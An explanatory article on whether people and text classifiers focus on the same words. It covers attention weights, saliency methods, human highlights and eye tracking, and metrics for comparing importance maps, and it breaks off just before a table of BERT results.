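# Do people and text classifiers focus on the same words?

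## What does it mean for a reader or a classifier to focus on a word?

Text classification means sorting pieces of writing into fixed categories, such as spam or not spam, sport or politics, and favourable or unfavourable reviews. Neural networks now do simple versions of this nearly as well as people. In *Human Attention Maps for Text Classification* (Sen, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2020), people judging 50-word Yelp reviews matched the reviewer's star rating 96 percent of the time, and the best network matched it 93 percent of the time. A person and a network can choose the same label for different reasons, so researchers also compare which words mattered to each. A person can mark those words, or an eye tracker can time how long the person looks at them. For a network, researchers read internal numbers or compute how strongly each word affects the output.

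A sentiment classifier takes a text and outputs a probability for each label, here positive and negative. It learns from labeled examples. Sen and colleagues counted reviews with one or two stars as negative and those with four or five as positive, and left out three-star reviews because they may lean neither way. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the network's internal numbers so that the correct label receives a higher probability.

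Consider an invented sentence from such a review:

> The waiter was slow but the food was wonderful

Most people would call the sentence positive, and a good classifier might give that label a probability of 0.7. The sentence also contains a complaint, and the word "but" signals which half should count more.

A network's design determines what information it has at each word. A recurrent network processes the words in order and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each one. At "slow", the state summarizes "The waiter was slow" and contains nothing about the words after it. A bidirectional recurrent network adds a second pass from the end of the sentence to the beginning and joins the two states at each word, so the numbers at "slow" also reflect the praise later in the sentence.

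A transformer processes all the words together, and in each of its layers every position takes in information from other positions. BERT, a widely used transformer, lets each position draw on the words to its left and right. Developers train it first on a large body of general text and then on labelled examples of the task, a step called fine-tuning. Today's large language models mostly descend from a different part of the transformer design, the decoder (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and Arapakis, 2025, *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models*). A decoder predicts the next piece of text from the pieces before it, so the numbers at "slow" again contain no information from the second clause. A user can have such a model classify a review just by asking for the label, which the model produces as its next word.

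### The importance map

An importance map is a list that scores each word of a text by how much it mattered to a person or a model. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) writes a model's map as $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where the real number $a_i$ estimates how important token $x_i$ is to the model's prediction. A token is the unit a model works with, often a whole word but sometimes a fragment of one. To get one score per word, researchers have to combine the scores of a word's fragments. In *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022) use the highest.

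Here are four maps of the example sentence, with invented numbers. The last column shows how much deleting each word lowers the probability of "positive".

| Word | Highlight | Total reading time (ms) | Attention weight | Saliency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| waiter | 0 | 310 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| was | 0 | 120 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| slow | 0 | 260 | 0.17 | −0.21 |
| but | 0 | 140 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
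| the | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| food | 1 | 240 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| was | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| wonderful | 1 | 390 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

The columns use different scales. A highlight either marks a word or doesn't. Attention weights add up to 1, so one word can gain only if another loses. The saliency score of "slow" is negative because the model would give "positive" a higher probability without that word. Highlights and reading times can't be negative.

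The zero for "but" in the first column is realistic. Sen and colleagues found no coordinating conjunctions among the words that all three of their annotators highlighted in 50-word reviews. Conjunctions made up about 1 percent of the words that received the most attention in their bidirectional network. "But" is also hard for any map to represent because it has no sentiment of its own and instead changes how "slow" and "wonderful" combine. Sun describes a richer format with a score $a_{ij}$ for every pair of tokens, but a highlight or a reading time gives only one value per word to compare it with.

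### Where attention weights come from

Attention entered language processing through translation. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) let a recurrent network use a weighted sum of the hidden states at all positions, so that it did not have to compress a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers. An attention weight is a number computed inside a network that sets how much one position contributes to such a sum.

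Sen and colleagues apply this scheme, additive attention, to classification. With $h_i$ as the hidden state at word $i$, the network computes

$$u_i = \tanh(W h_i + b), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(u_i^\top u)}{\sum_t \exp(u_t^\top u)}, \qquad c = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i .$$

Training sets the values of $W$, $b$ and $u$. The product $u_i^\top u$ gives each word a raw score. The middle formula, the softmax, raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the weights are all positive and add up to 1. A final layer then computes the label probabilities from the weighted sum $c$. The exponential turns differences between scores into ratios between weights, so a word that scores 1 higher than another gets about 2.7 times its weight. In the table, "wonderful" has a weight of 0.45 and "slow" has 0.17, so their raw scores differ by just under 1.

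Strictly, the weight applies to a position in the sentence, and only loosely to the word there. In a network that reads from left to right, the hidden state at "wonderful" summarizes the entire sentence, so a weight of 0.45 on that state may partly reflect "but", or even "waiter".

Transformers take this further, because every position does its own weighting of all the positions open to it. This is self-attention. A layer multiplies the vector (the list of numbers) at each position by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. How much position $i$ draws on position $j$ depends on how well the query of $i$ matches the key of $j$:

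$$\tilde{A} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

The rows of $Q$ and $K$ hold the queries and keys, $d_k$ is the length of a key, and the softmax runs along each row. Multiplying $\tilde{A}$ by the matrix of values $V$ gives each position its new vector. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads that each have their own three matrices, and then joins the results. In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) count $l \times h \times t \times t$ attention weights for a text of $t$ tokens in a model with $l$ layers of $h$ heads each. The standard small version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads and adds two special positions to the text, one of which serves as a summary for the classifier. If each word is one token, the nine-word example yields 17,424 weights, while an importance map has only one number for each of the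 nine words.

One option is to average the attention weights of the last layer's heads, as Brandl and colleagues do for one of their maps. By the last layer, however, the vector at each position mixes information from much of the sentence, so the weights on these vectors may no longer single out any word. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) found that the weights were almost uniform above the third layer of a six-layer transformer that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural.

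Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention flow as a remedy. It traces attention through all layers back to the input words by treating each position in each layer as a junction, and each attention weight as a pipe whose capacity equals the weight. An algorithm finds the largest amount that can flow from the summary position at the top down to a given input word. No pipe may carry more than its capacity, and whatever enters a junction between the two ends must leave it. A path through pipes of 0.5 and 0.4 can therefore carry at most 0.4. Paths that share a pipe must also share its capacity, so their separate maximums can't simply be added. Abnar and Zuidema also offer a simpler variant, attention rollout, which treats the weights as proportions. It multiplies the weights along each path, giving 0.2 in this example, and sums the results over all paths.

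Both methods must correct for a transformer's residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output so that each position keeps part of its earlier vector. Abnar and Zuidema average a layer's attention heads into one matrix $W_{att}$ and replace it with $A = 0.5\,W_{att} + 0.5\,I$, where the identity matrix $I$ stands for each position's link to itself.

Attention flow is still an approximation, as Abnar and Zuidema acknowledge, and it leaves out much of what a transformer computes. In a decoder, it also needs a further correction because it favours the first words of a text, which more positions can draw on. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht point out that if one maximises the flow to all the words in a single problem, the total has one correct value but can often be divided among the words in several ways. Two correct algorithms can therefore return different maps. Their version adds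 a term that leaves only one solution.

### Saliency scores

A saliency score measures a word's effect on the model's output without using attention weights. The most direct way to get one is to delete the word, or replace it with a placeholder, then run the model again and record the change. Deletion can leave text that isn't ordinary English, such as "The waiter was slow the food was wonderful". Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, raise the equivalent concern about altered images: the network's output score may drop simply because the training data contained nothing like the altered input.

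Gradients avoid the removal. A gradient is the slope of the output with respect to an input, that is, how fast the probability would change under a tiny nudge to the numbers that represent a word. A common score multiplies the slope by the input value. Sundararajan and colleagues show how this can go wrong with a network of one variable,

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x).$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays there. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient attributes none of the output to $x$, even though raising $x$ from 0 to 2 produced all of it. A classifier that already assigns its label a probability near 1 may be in a similarly flat region.

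Their solution, integrated gradients, collects the slopes along the whole way from a neutral starting point $x'$, the baseline, to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

In the toy case, the slope is 1 for the first half of the way and 0 for the second. The integral is one half and the distance is 2, so $x$ receives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. For text, they suggest a vector of zeros as the baseline. A word enters the network as a list of numbers, its embedding, so its score is the sum of the scores for those numbers. The scores depend on the baseline, which the person using the method has to choose.

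Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time. Under the simplest rule, a unit divides its relevance among the units below it in proportion to what each contributed. If a unit with relevance 0.6 received 2 from one unit and 1 from another, it passes 0.4 back to the first and 0.2 to the second. A word's score is the relevance that reaches its embedding. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks with identical outputs for every input can have different relevance scores because they are built differently.

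Most of these techniques began with classifiers that have a fixed set of labels. Sun notes that researchers have recently adapted them to decoder models and to answers several tokens long.

### Highlights and eye movements

A highlight, also called a human rationale, is the set of words a person marks as the reason for the label they chose. Sen and colleagues tried two procedures on eight participants. In one, people read the review, chose a label and then reread the text to mark words. In the other, they could mark words while reading. When participants read first, they agreed with one another slightly more often (73 percent versus 69 percent), and fewer of the marked words contradicted the chosen label. Eight people is thin evidence, but Sen and colleagues based the design of the main study on this result. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, labelled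 5,000 reviews as positive, negative or neither and then highlighted the words behind their choice, with three workers for each review.

People therefore highlight text after they decide, to explain their decision. Some mark single words and others whole sentences. One mixed review in the collection advised readers to "go for it" if they wanted a quick meal and "otherwise look elsewhere". One worker called the review positive and marked the first phrase, while another called it negative and marked the second. Because people differ, it makes little sense to expect a model to agree perfectly with any one of them. Models are usually compared with the human ceiling, which is the agreement between two people on the same text.

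Eye tracking records where people look as they read. The eye alternates between fixations, which are pauses on a spot of text, and saccades, which are quick jumps during which it takes in no visual information. A word's total reading time is the combined length of all fixations on it, including those made when the reader returns to it. Readers skip many short, common words, which is why both instances of "the" in the table have a time of zero. Brandl and colleagues build their human maps from recordings of 12 native English speakers, averaging each word's total reading time across readers.

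Researchers who treat such times as importance scores rely on the eye-mind assumption, which the psychologists Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter proposed in 1980. Under this assumption, the eye rests on a word for as long as the mind is processing it. But readers do more with a word than weigh it for a label, and they also look longer at long or rare words in ordinary reading. Studies therefore include a task-free baseline, which consists of scores that contain no information about the task, such as word length or word frequency. (This baseline is unrelated to the one in integrated gradients.) Brandl and colleagues use the negative logarithm of each word's frequency in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, so that rare words score high.

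### Plausible maps and faithful maps

A model's importance map can be good in two separate senses, plausibility and faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. In practice, a map's plausibility means how well it agrees with human judgement, and Sun describes overlap with human highlights as the common proxy for this. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model's answer was correct.

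Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap with a fictional system. It displays a map that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People would soon do better with these maps than without them, because they would learn to distrust an answer when punctuation was highlighted. But every map would be false, because the model used none of the highlighted text.

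Human approval therefore doesn't test whether a map is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a map as a claim about which parts of the input the model's decision depended on, which can be checked against the model itself. In one such check, input reduction, researchers add or remove words in the order of their scores and observe how the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any method to pass every such test, and they argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree.

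Suppose a sentiment model's map gives "but" a high score, while no reader highlights the word or pauses on it. The model may be using a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when the data change. This would happen if most training reviews containing "but" were positive by chance. The model may instead be using valid evidence that readers didn't use, since "but" signals which clause gives the overall opinion. The map may also not reflect what the model used, in which case the output would have been much the same without the word. Or the human record may not reflect what readers used, because they relied on "but" without highlighting it or pausing on it.

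## How is the match measured, and what counts as a good one?

A comparison starts with two importance maps of the same text, one from a person and one from a model, and reduces them to a single number. Researchers use several formulas for this, and the formulas can disagree sharply about the same two maps. Take another invented sentence. A person calls it negative and highlights "painfully" and "slow":

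| | the | service | was | painfully | slow | tonight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model's score | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.08 |

### AUC and overlap

Sen and colleagues use the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. To draw the curve, one lowers a cut-off through the model's scores and plots, at each step, the share of highlighted words above the cut-off against the share of other words above it. There is an easier way to think about the area. Pick one highlighted word and one unhighlighted word at random: the AUC is the probability that the model gives the highlighted word the higher score, with ties counting as half. If $H$ is the set of highlighted words, $U$ the set of all the others and $m_i$ the model's score for word $i$, then

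$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{|H|\,|U|} \sum_{i \in H} \sum_{j \in U} \Big( \mathbf{1}[m_i > m_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[m_i = m_j] \Big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The example has two highlighted words and four others, so there are eight pairs. "Slow" outscores all four of the others. "Painfully" outscores "the", "was" and "tonight" but loses to "service". The AUC is 7/8, or 0.875, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random scores average 0.5.

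AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so "service" could have any score between 0.10 and 0.42 without changing the result. In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) compared eight measures on maps that predict where people look in images, and found that AUC mostly ignores low scores in the wrong places. A text model could spread half its attention weight thinly over unhighlighted words and still reach an AUC of 1, as long as each of those words scored below every highlighted word.

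Overlap measures compare two sets of words, so the model's scores need a cut-off. A common choice is to keep as many words as the person highlighted. With $M$ as the model's set,

$$J = \frac{|H \cap M|}{|H \cup M|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,|H \cap M|}{|H| + |M|}.$$

The match can be measured by the Jaccard overlap, also called intersection over union, or by the token F1. Suppose the model's top two words are "slow" and "service", and a person marked two words, one of which is the same. The sets share one word and contain three distinct words between them, so the Jaccard overlap is 1/3 and the token F1 is 1/2. On a single text $F_1 = 2J/(1+J)$, where $J$ is the Jaccard overlap, so both measures rank competing maps of the model's focus in the same order.

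The maps score 0.875 on AUC but 0.33 on Jaccard overlap because of a single error, ranking "service" above "painfully". AUC counts this as one wrong pair out of eight. Jaccard overlap drops more because the error both removes "painfully" from the shared words and adds "service" to the union, and "painfully" gets no credit for ranking third. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with human highlights, also uses a stricter rule for phrases, which counts a match only if the model's phrase and the person's overlap by more than half. "Slow" is exactly half of "painfully slow", so the model scores zero under that rule.

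AUC and overlap can differ much more in a long text. Suppose a person highlights five words of a 200-word review, and the model ranks ten other words above all five. The AUC is still 0.95, but none of the model's top five words are ones the person highlighted. Overlap is the better measure if a user will see only the model's top few words. AUC is better for judging the whole ordering, and it doesn't require choosing a cut-off.

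### Correlation and divergence

Reading times have no natural line between words that count and words that don't, so researchers who use them mostly compute correlations. Pearson's coefficient, for human scores $h_i$ and model scores $m_i$ with averages $\bar h$ and $\bar m$, is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)(m_i - \bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2 \; \sum_i (m_i - \bar m)^2}}.$$

Pearson's coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and ignores the overall level and spread of the scores, so a reader who takes twice as long over every word gets the same coefficient. But one extreme score can dominate it. Spearman's coefficient applies the same formula to ranks, with tied words sharing their average rank, so it depends only on order. Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, chose a rank correlation because a setting called temperature can make attention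 weights more peaked or more even without changing their order. The choice may not matter much in practice. Brandl and colleagues computed both coefficients between model maps and reading times, and the values hardly differed.

Correlation can also hide real differences. Hahn and Keller (2016), in *Modeling Human Reading with Neural Attention*, built a network that simulates which words readers fixate, and compared its fixation rates for nouns, verbs and other word classes with those of people. Word frequency alone correlated with the human rates about as well as the network did. But the network had a lower mean squared error, which compares the actual values, because the frequency-based rates were too extreme.

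Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is sensitive to the actual values too. It treats both maps as probability distributions, each adding up to 1:

$$D(h \,\|\, m) = \sum_i h_i \ln \frac{h_i}{m_i}.$$

A divergence of zero means that the maps are identical, and there is no upper limit. Highlighting two words gives each a score of 0.5 and every other word 0, so in the example only the model's scores for "painfully" and "slow" enter the sum. The result is 0.89, slightly better than the 1.10 of a uniform map that gives every word 1/6. Squaring the model's scores and rescaling them to add up to 1 has the same effect as doubling the raw scores before the softmax. The order doesn't change, so AUC, overlap and Spearman's coefficient stay the same. But the score of "painfully" falls from 0.10 to 0.03 and the divergence rises to 1.23, worse than the uniform map.

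Bylinskii and colleagues tested this sensitivity by taking maps of where people had looked in photographs and setting a random quarter of the above-average pixels to zero. Pearson's coefficient with the original map fell from 1 to 0.85, and AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.85. The divergence rose from 0 to 2.55, which is worse than the 2.09 scored by a uniform map. A zero where people did look would make the divergence infinite, so software adds a tiny constant, and the size of that constant affects the result.

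### How much overlap chance produces

In the example, a Jaccard overlap of 1/3 is not far above chance. Of the 15 ways to pick two words from the six, one hits both highlighted words, eight hit one and six miss both, so a random pick has an expected overlap of $(1 + 8 \times \tfrac13)/15 \approx 0.24$. Nine of the 15 picks do at least as well as the model. By contrast, only 2 in 15 random orderings would reach the model's AUC.

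For longer texts, two random maps that each mark a share $p$ of the words have a Jaccard overlap of about $p^2/(2p - p^2) = p/(2-p)$. If each marks half the words, they share about a quarter of the text and together cover about three quarters, so their overlap is about 1/3. With three such maps, about an eighth of the words are marked in all of them and seven eighths in at least one, so the overlap is about 1/7.

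*A Comparative Study on Textual Saliency of Styles* (de Langis and Kang, 2022) compared maps of salient text from eye movements, highlights and integrated gradients on 90 short texts. In each map, a stretch of text counted as salient if it scored above the median. The eye-tracking maps had a Jaccard overlap of 0.26 to 0.31 with each of the other two, and the three-way overlap was 0.05 to 0.06. De Langis and Kang describe this as some intersection, but if the median split each map in half, random maps would have reached 0.33 and 0.14. The highlights may not have split evenly, because an average over three people can take only four values and many stretches must tie. Still, most of the Pearson correlations between the maps were near zero, which also suggests that the overlap was due to chance.

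For some measures, the chance level varies with the dataset. For graded scores, DeYoung and colleagues use the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of the model's chosen words that people highlighted and recall is the share of highlighted words that the model chose. Random scores got 0.014 on long reports of medical trials, where people mark very little of the text, and 0.594 on short commonsense questions. LIME, a saliency method that fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of a text, got 0.544 on the commonsense questions, which is below chance. It got 0.513 on a dataset of sentence pairs, well above the 0.357 that random scores got there.

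One remedy is to rescale a score as (score − chance) / (best possible − chance). In the six-word example, this turns the AUC into 0.75 and the Jaccard overlap into 0.12. Sen and colleagues use the same rescaling when they compare how often people and models select each part of speech. On 50-word reviews, words picked at random have a correlation of 0.85 with the human distribution, so a network's 0.93 becomes 0.54.

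### The human ceiling

On those 50-word reviews, the human ceiling (the agreement between two people) was an AUC of only 0.73 to 0.75, so a model that reached 0.70 would match a person almost as well as a second person does.

A model can score above the ceiling on AUC. A person's highlight either marks a word or doesn't, which leaves many words tied, while a model's graded scores can put those words in the right order. The ceiling also depends on how researchers compute it. For a dataset with three annotators, DeYoung and colleagues compare each person with the majority vote, which includes that person's own vote. If three people marked words by tossing coins, each would still have a token F1 of 0.75 with their majority. A model's output isn't counted in the majority, so this ceiling is too high for a model.

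Bylinskii and colleagues had 39 people view each photograph. One viewer's map predicted where the others looked with an AUC of 0.80. They also measured how well groups of increasing size predicted one another, and extrapolated to an AUC of 0.92 for an unlimited number of viewers. Under KL divergence, a single viewer's map scored 6.19, far worse than a uniform map's 2.09, because one person's few fixations leave most of the image at zero. KL divergence is therefore a poor choice for records that sparse.

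### The task-free baseline

A model can also agree with people for reasons that have nothing to do with the task. In the six-word example, word length is a task-free baseline:

| Measure | Model's scores | Word length | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Jaccard overlap of top two | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Token F1 of top two | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Spearman | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0 |
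| Pearson | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0 |
| KL divergence (lower is better) | 0.89 | 1.01 | 1.10 (uniform map) |

Counting letters does as well as the model on overlap, and its AUC is more than halfway from chance to the model's. This is only one sentence, but the same thing can happen across a whole dataset.

In a study of images, Das and colleagues showed people a blurred picture, a question about it and the correct answer, and asked them to sharpen the regions someone would need to see to answer the question. They then computed rank correlations between these human maps and the attention maps of two question-answering networks, one of which produces separate maps for the words, phrases and whole question. Their task-free baseline was a model trained to predict where people look when they view a picture without a question.

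| Map compared with human maps | All human maps | Off-centre human maps only |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked attention network | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Co-attention network, words | 0.246 | 0.062 |
| Co-attention network, phrases | 0.256 | 0.048 |
| Co-attention network, whole question | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Free-viewing model | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Another person | 0.623 | not given |

The free-viewing model was given no information about the question, yet it matched the human maps almost twice as well as any attention map did. Position explains much of this, since people tend to look at the middle of a picture and photographers tend to put the subject there. An artificial map that simply favoured the centre had a correlation of 0.458 with the human maps and 0.877 with the free-viewing model.

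Das and colleagues then dropped every human map that correlated positively with the centre map, and the order reversed. All four attention maps now scored above the free-viewing model, and they highlight the whole-question map, which beat it clearly. The reversal is partly due to the selection, since a model that mostly predicts the centre can hardly do well on human maps chosen for avoiding it. The best attention map's score also fell from 0.264 to 0.114, which is probably more informative because it suggests that much of the original agreement came from pictures where people looked at the middle.

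Another option is to keep all the data and measure how much a model adds to the baseline. Bylinskii and colleagues describe a measure called information gain, the average of $\log_2 m_i - \log_2 b_i$ over the places where people looked, with $b_i$ as the baseline's score. In the example, with word length as the baseline, the model's gain on the highlighted words is 0.17 bits per word. Bylinskii and colleagues also warn against discounting centre bias entirely, because it is part of how people view pictures. Similarly, longer fixations on long words are part of how people read, but they aren't evidence that a model and a reader weigh a text in the same way when choosing a label.

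### Choices that move the result

Researchers can score each text separately and average the results, as *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025) does for people reading chatbot answers, or pool all the words and compute a single coefficient. Pooling can produce a positive correlation even when the model and the reader disagree within every text. Suppose a model gives the words of a two-word text scores of 0.6 and 0.4, and a reader spends 300 and 400 milliseconds on them. In a four-word text, the model's scores are 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and the reading times are 100, 100, 200 and 200 milliseconds. Spearman's coefficient is −1 in each text but 0.45 for all six words together, because the shorter text has both higher scores and longer times. This problem can easily arise with attention weights, which add up to 1 in every text and so are higher on average in shorter ones. Scoring texts separately avoids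 the problem but gives noisier values. Brandl and colleagues found that correlations fluctuated for short sentences. They report correlations at both the sentence and token levels to separate the effects of sentence length from those of word importance.

The AUC also depends on how word fragments are merged. Suppose the model splits "painfully" into "pain" with a score of 0.07 and "fully" with 0.03. Adding the scores gives the 0.10 in the example and an AUC of 0.875. Taking the higher score, as Brandl and colleagues do, puts the word below "tonight" and lowers the AUC to 0.75. Averaging the scores, as de Langis and Kang do for integrated gradients, ties the word with "the" and "was" and lowers the AUC to 0.625. De Langis and Kang also join each function word to the nearest content word before making comparisons, because readers skip many short words.

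Averaging people before the comparison usually raises the score, since their individual quirks partly cancel out. If a model has a Pearson correlation of $r$ with each of $n$ readers, and the readers have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, its correlation with the average of their standardised maps is

$$r \sqrt{\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}}.$$

If the model's correlation with each reader is $r = 0.30$ and the correlation between any two readers is $\rho = 0.40$, the model's correlation with the average of 12 readers is 0.45. That is above the two-person ceiling of 0.40, so the model would seem to match people better than they match one another, even though it agrees with each reader less than another reader does. A fair ceiling would be the correlation between one reader and the average of the rest.

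With highlights, the corresponding choice is how many people must mark a word before it counts. In Sen and colleagues' 50-word reviews, each person highlighted 10 to 12 words on average. All three people marked about 5 words per review, and at least one person marked about 22. A model that picked words at random, always as many as the human map contains, would have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.05 with the map if all three people must mark a word, and about 0.28, roughly five times as high, if one person is enough.

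## Do classifiers focus on the words that people highlight?

An early comparison, *Human versus Machine Attention in Document Classification* (Pappas and Popescu-Belis, 2016), scored whole sentences. For its dataset, *HATDOC*, at least four people judged how much each of 1,662 sentences from 100 audiobook reviews explained the ratings for story, performance and overall quality. Pappas and Popescu-Belis trained a model with one layer of attention over sentences on 50,000 reviews and their ratings, without any human judgements of sentences. They then tested how well its attention weights predicted the human judgements. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time, and any accuracy above that would have to come from learning to predict the ratings.

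### Three networks on Yelp reviews

Sen and colleagues moved the comparison to single words. Each of their 5,000 Yelp reviews had highlights from three people, and their three networks again learned only from ratings. Two are recurrent networks with additive attention, one processing the review from left to right and the other in both directions. The third selects some words and classifies the review from those alone. Its training penalizes selecting many words or scattered ones. Sen and colleagues trained separate versions for reviews of 50, 100 and 200 words.

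| | 50 words | 100 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC with one person's highlights: | | | |
| Another person | 0.73–0.75 | 0.71–0.74 | 0.69–0.71 |
| Bidirectional network | 0.69–0.70 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.61 |
| Left-to-right network | 0.57–0.59 | 0.57–0.59 | 0.60 |
| Select-then-classify network | 0.62–0.63 | 0.55 | 0.51–0.52 |
| Share of reviews labelled correctly: | | | |
| People | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
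| Bidirectional network | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Left-to-right network | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Select-then-classify network | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

On 50-word reviews, the bidirectional network's attention weights match one person's highlights almost as well as a second person's highlights do. On a scale where 0 is chance (a raw score of 0.50) and 1 is the average agreement between two people (0.74), the bidirectional network scores about 0.8 and the left-to-right network about 0.35. Their accuracy differs by only two percentage points, so a classifier can do well on this task even when its attention weights bear little resemblance to human highlights.

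Sen and colleagues suggest that the bidirectional network comes closer to people's highlights because, like people, it has information from both sides of each word. That may be right, but the difference could also arise because attention weights apply to hidden states rather than to the words themselves. The left-to-right network can put its weight on a later position whose hidden state already contains information from a highlighted word, so its low AUC doesn't show that it ignored what people highlighted.

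The select-then-classify network is at a disadvantage in this table because it either selects a word or doesn't, while graded attention weights can earn partial credit for how they rank words. Sen and colleagues also tuned it to select about as many words as people do, although it classifies better with more. If a person and the network each mark 11 words of a 50-word review, an AUC of 0.62 means that they share four or five words. Random picks would share two or three, and two people with an AUC of 0.74 would share six or seven.

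The bidirectional network agrees with people more on the words that all three annotators highlighted. On 50-word reviews, its AUC rises to 0.79 for those words and falls to 0.64 for words that at least one annotator highlighted. The network seems to give the most weight to the obvious words and to miss many of the more personal choices. An annotator who marks 11 words, including the five that everyone marked, would still score higher than the network on those five, at about 0.93, partly because their own vote helped select them. The left-to-right network's AUC stays at 0.59 even on the words that all three highlighted.

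In 200-word reviews, the bidirectional network loses most of its advantage. Both recurrent networks have an AUC of about 0.60, while people still agree with one another at about 0.70. The difficulty of longer texts probably explains only part of the bidirectional network's decline. Sen and colleagues point out that long reviews contain more conflicting statements and make the overall opinion harder to spot, but this should affect people too, and their agreement falls by only about 0.04, compared with 0.08 for the network.

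### The kinds of words that people and networks favour

A network could miss the exact words a person highlighted and still focus on the same kinds of words. To test this, Sen and colleagues correlated the part-of-speech distribution of the highlighted words with that of each network's top words. Random picks already reach 0.85 on 50-word reviews, so the scores rescaled for chance are more informative. They are 0.91 for the bidirectional network, 0.66 for the select-then-classify network and 0.54 for the left-to-right one. On 200-word reviews, the bidirectional network drops to 0.36, about the same as the left-to-right network's 0.37.

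Adjectives make up 24 percent of the words that all three people highlighted and 23 percent of the bidirectional network's top words. For singular nouns, the figures are 38 and 37 percent. Sen and colleagues report that adjectives make up 2 percent of the whole corpus and singular nouns 9 percent, which would mean that nouns are heavily overrepresented in both selections. But their corpus shares add up to only 32 percent, while the shares for people and for the network each add up to 100 percent. If the listed parts of speech cover the whole text, adjectives make up about 6 percent of it and singular nouns about 29 percent. With this correction, adjectives are still strongly overrepresented, but most of the difference for nouns disappears. The good results from random picks are also less surprising, since any selection would contain many nouns.

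This measure can't detect a network that picks the wrong adjectives. Sen and colleagues therefore also looked at sentiment, using a published list of positive and negative words. For each network and for the people, they divided the number of selected words that went against the review's overall verdict by the number that agreed with it. In positive reviews, the ratio was between 0.04 and 0.08 for everyone. Negative reviews of 50 words gave very different results:

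| | Positive words selected per negative word |
|---|---|
| People | 0.20 |
| Bidirectional network | 0.19 |
| Select-then-classify network | 0.44 |
| Left-to-right network | 2.28 |

People marked one positive word for every five negative ones. (Sen and colleagues write that people marked more positive words than negative ones, but their own ratio contradicts this.) In negative restaurant reviews, the left-to-right network gave its highest weights to more than twice as many positive words as negative ones.

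Negative reviews can contain praise, but the other networks' ratios are far lower on the same reviews. One example in WPI's *YELP-HAT Dataset*, the public release of these highlights, begins "Food is good, but service terrible" and later praises the food again. Complaints also use positive words in phrases such as "not good", where a left-to-right network's state at "good" would already include the "not".

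The figure of 2.28 is hard to reconcile with the network's accuracy if a high weight on "good" means that the word counted in the restaurant's favour. Half of the reviews are negative and the network labels 91 percent of all reviews correctly, so even if every error were on a negative review, it would still label about four in five of those correctly. Its weights on positive words must therefore reflect something other than support for the positive label.

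Sen and colleagues stress the similarities as much as the differences. They conclude that attention in a bidirectional network can be interpreted as a human-like explanation, that left-to-right networks differ significantly from people, and that the resemblance weakens as texts get longer. They also limit the claim to one task and one dataset, and accept earlier evidence that attention weights aren't faithful. Their positive conclusion rests mostly on the 50- and 100-word reviews, since little of the bidirectional network's special resemblance to people remains at 200 words.

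### Saliency scores from BERT

The Yelp networks were recurrent, and by 2020 transformers were already replacing recurrent networks. For most of the seven datasets in their benchmark, DeYoung and colleagues used classifiers with a recurrent layer and additive attention on top of BERT. They computed three maps from each classifier: the weights of the added attention layer, simple gradients, and LIME. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for the five datasets on which they used BERT.

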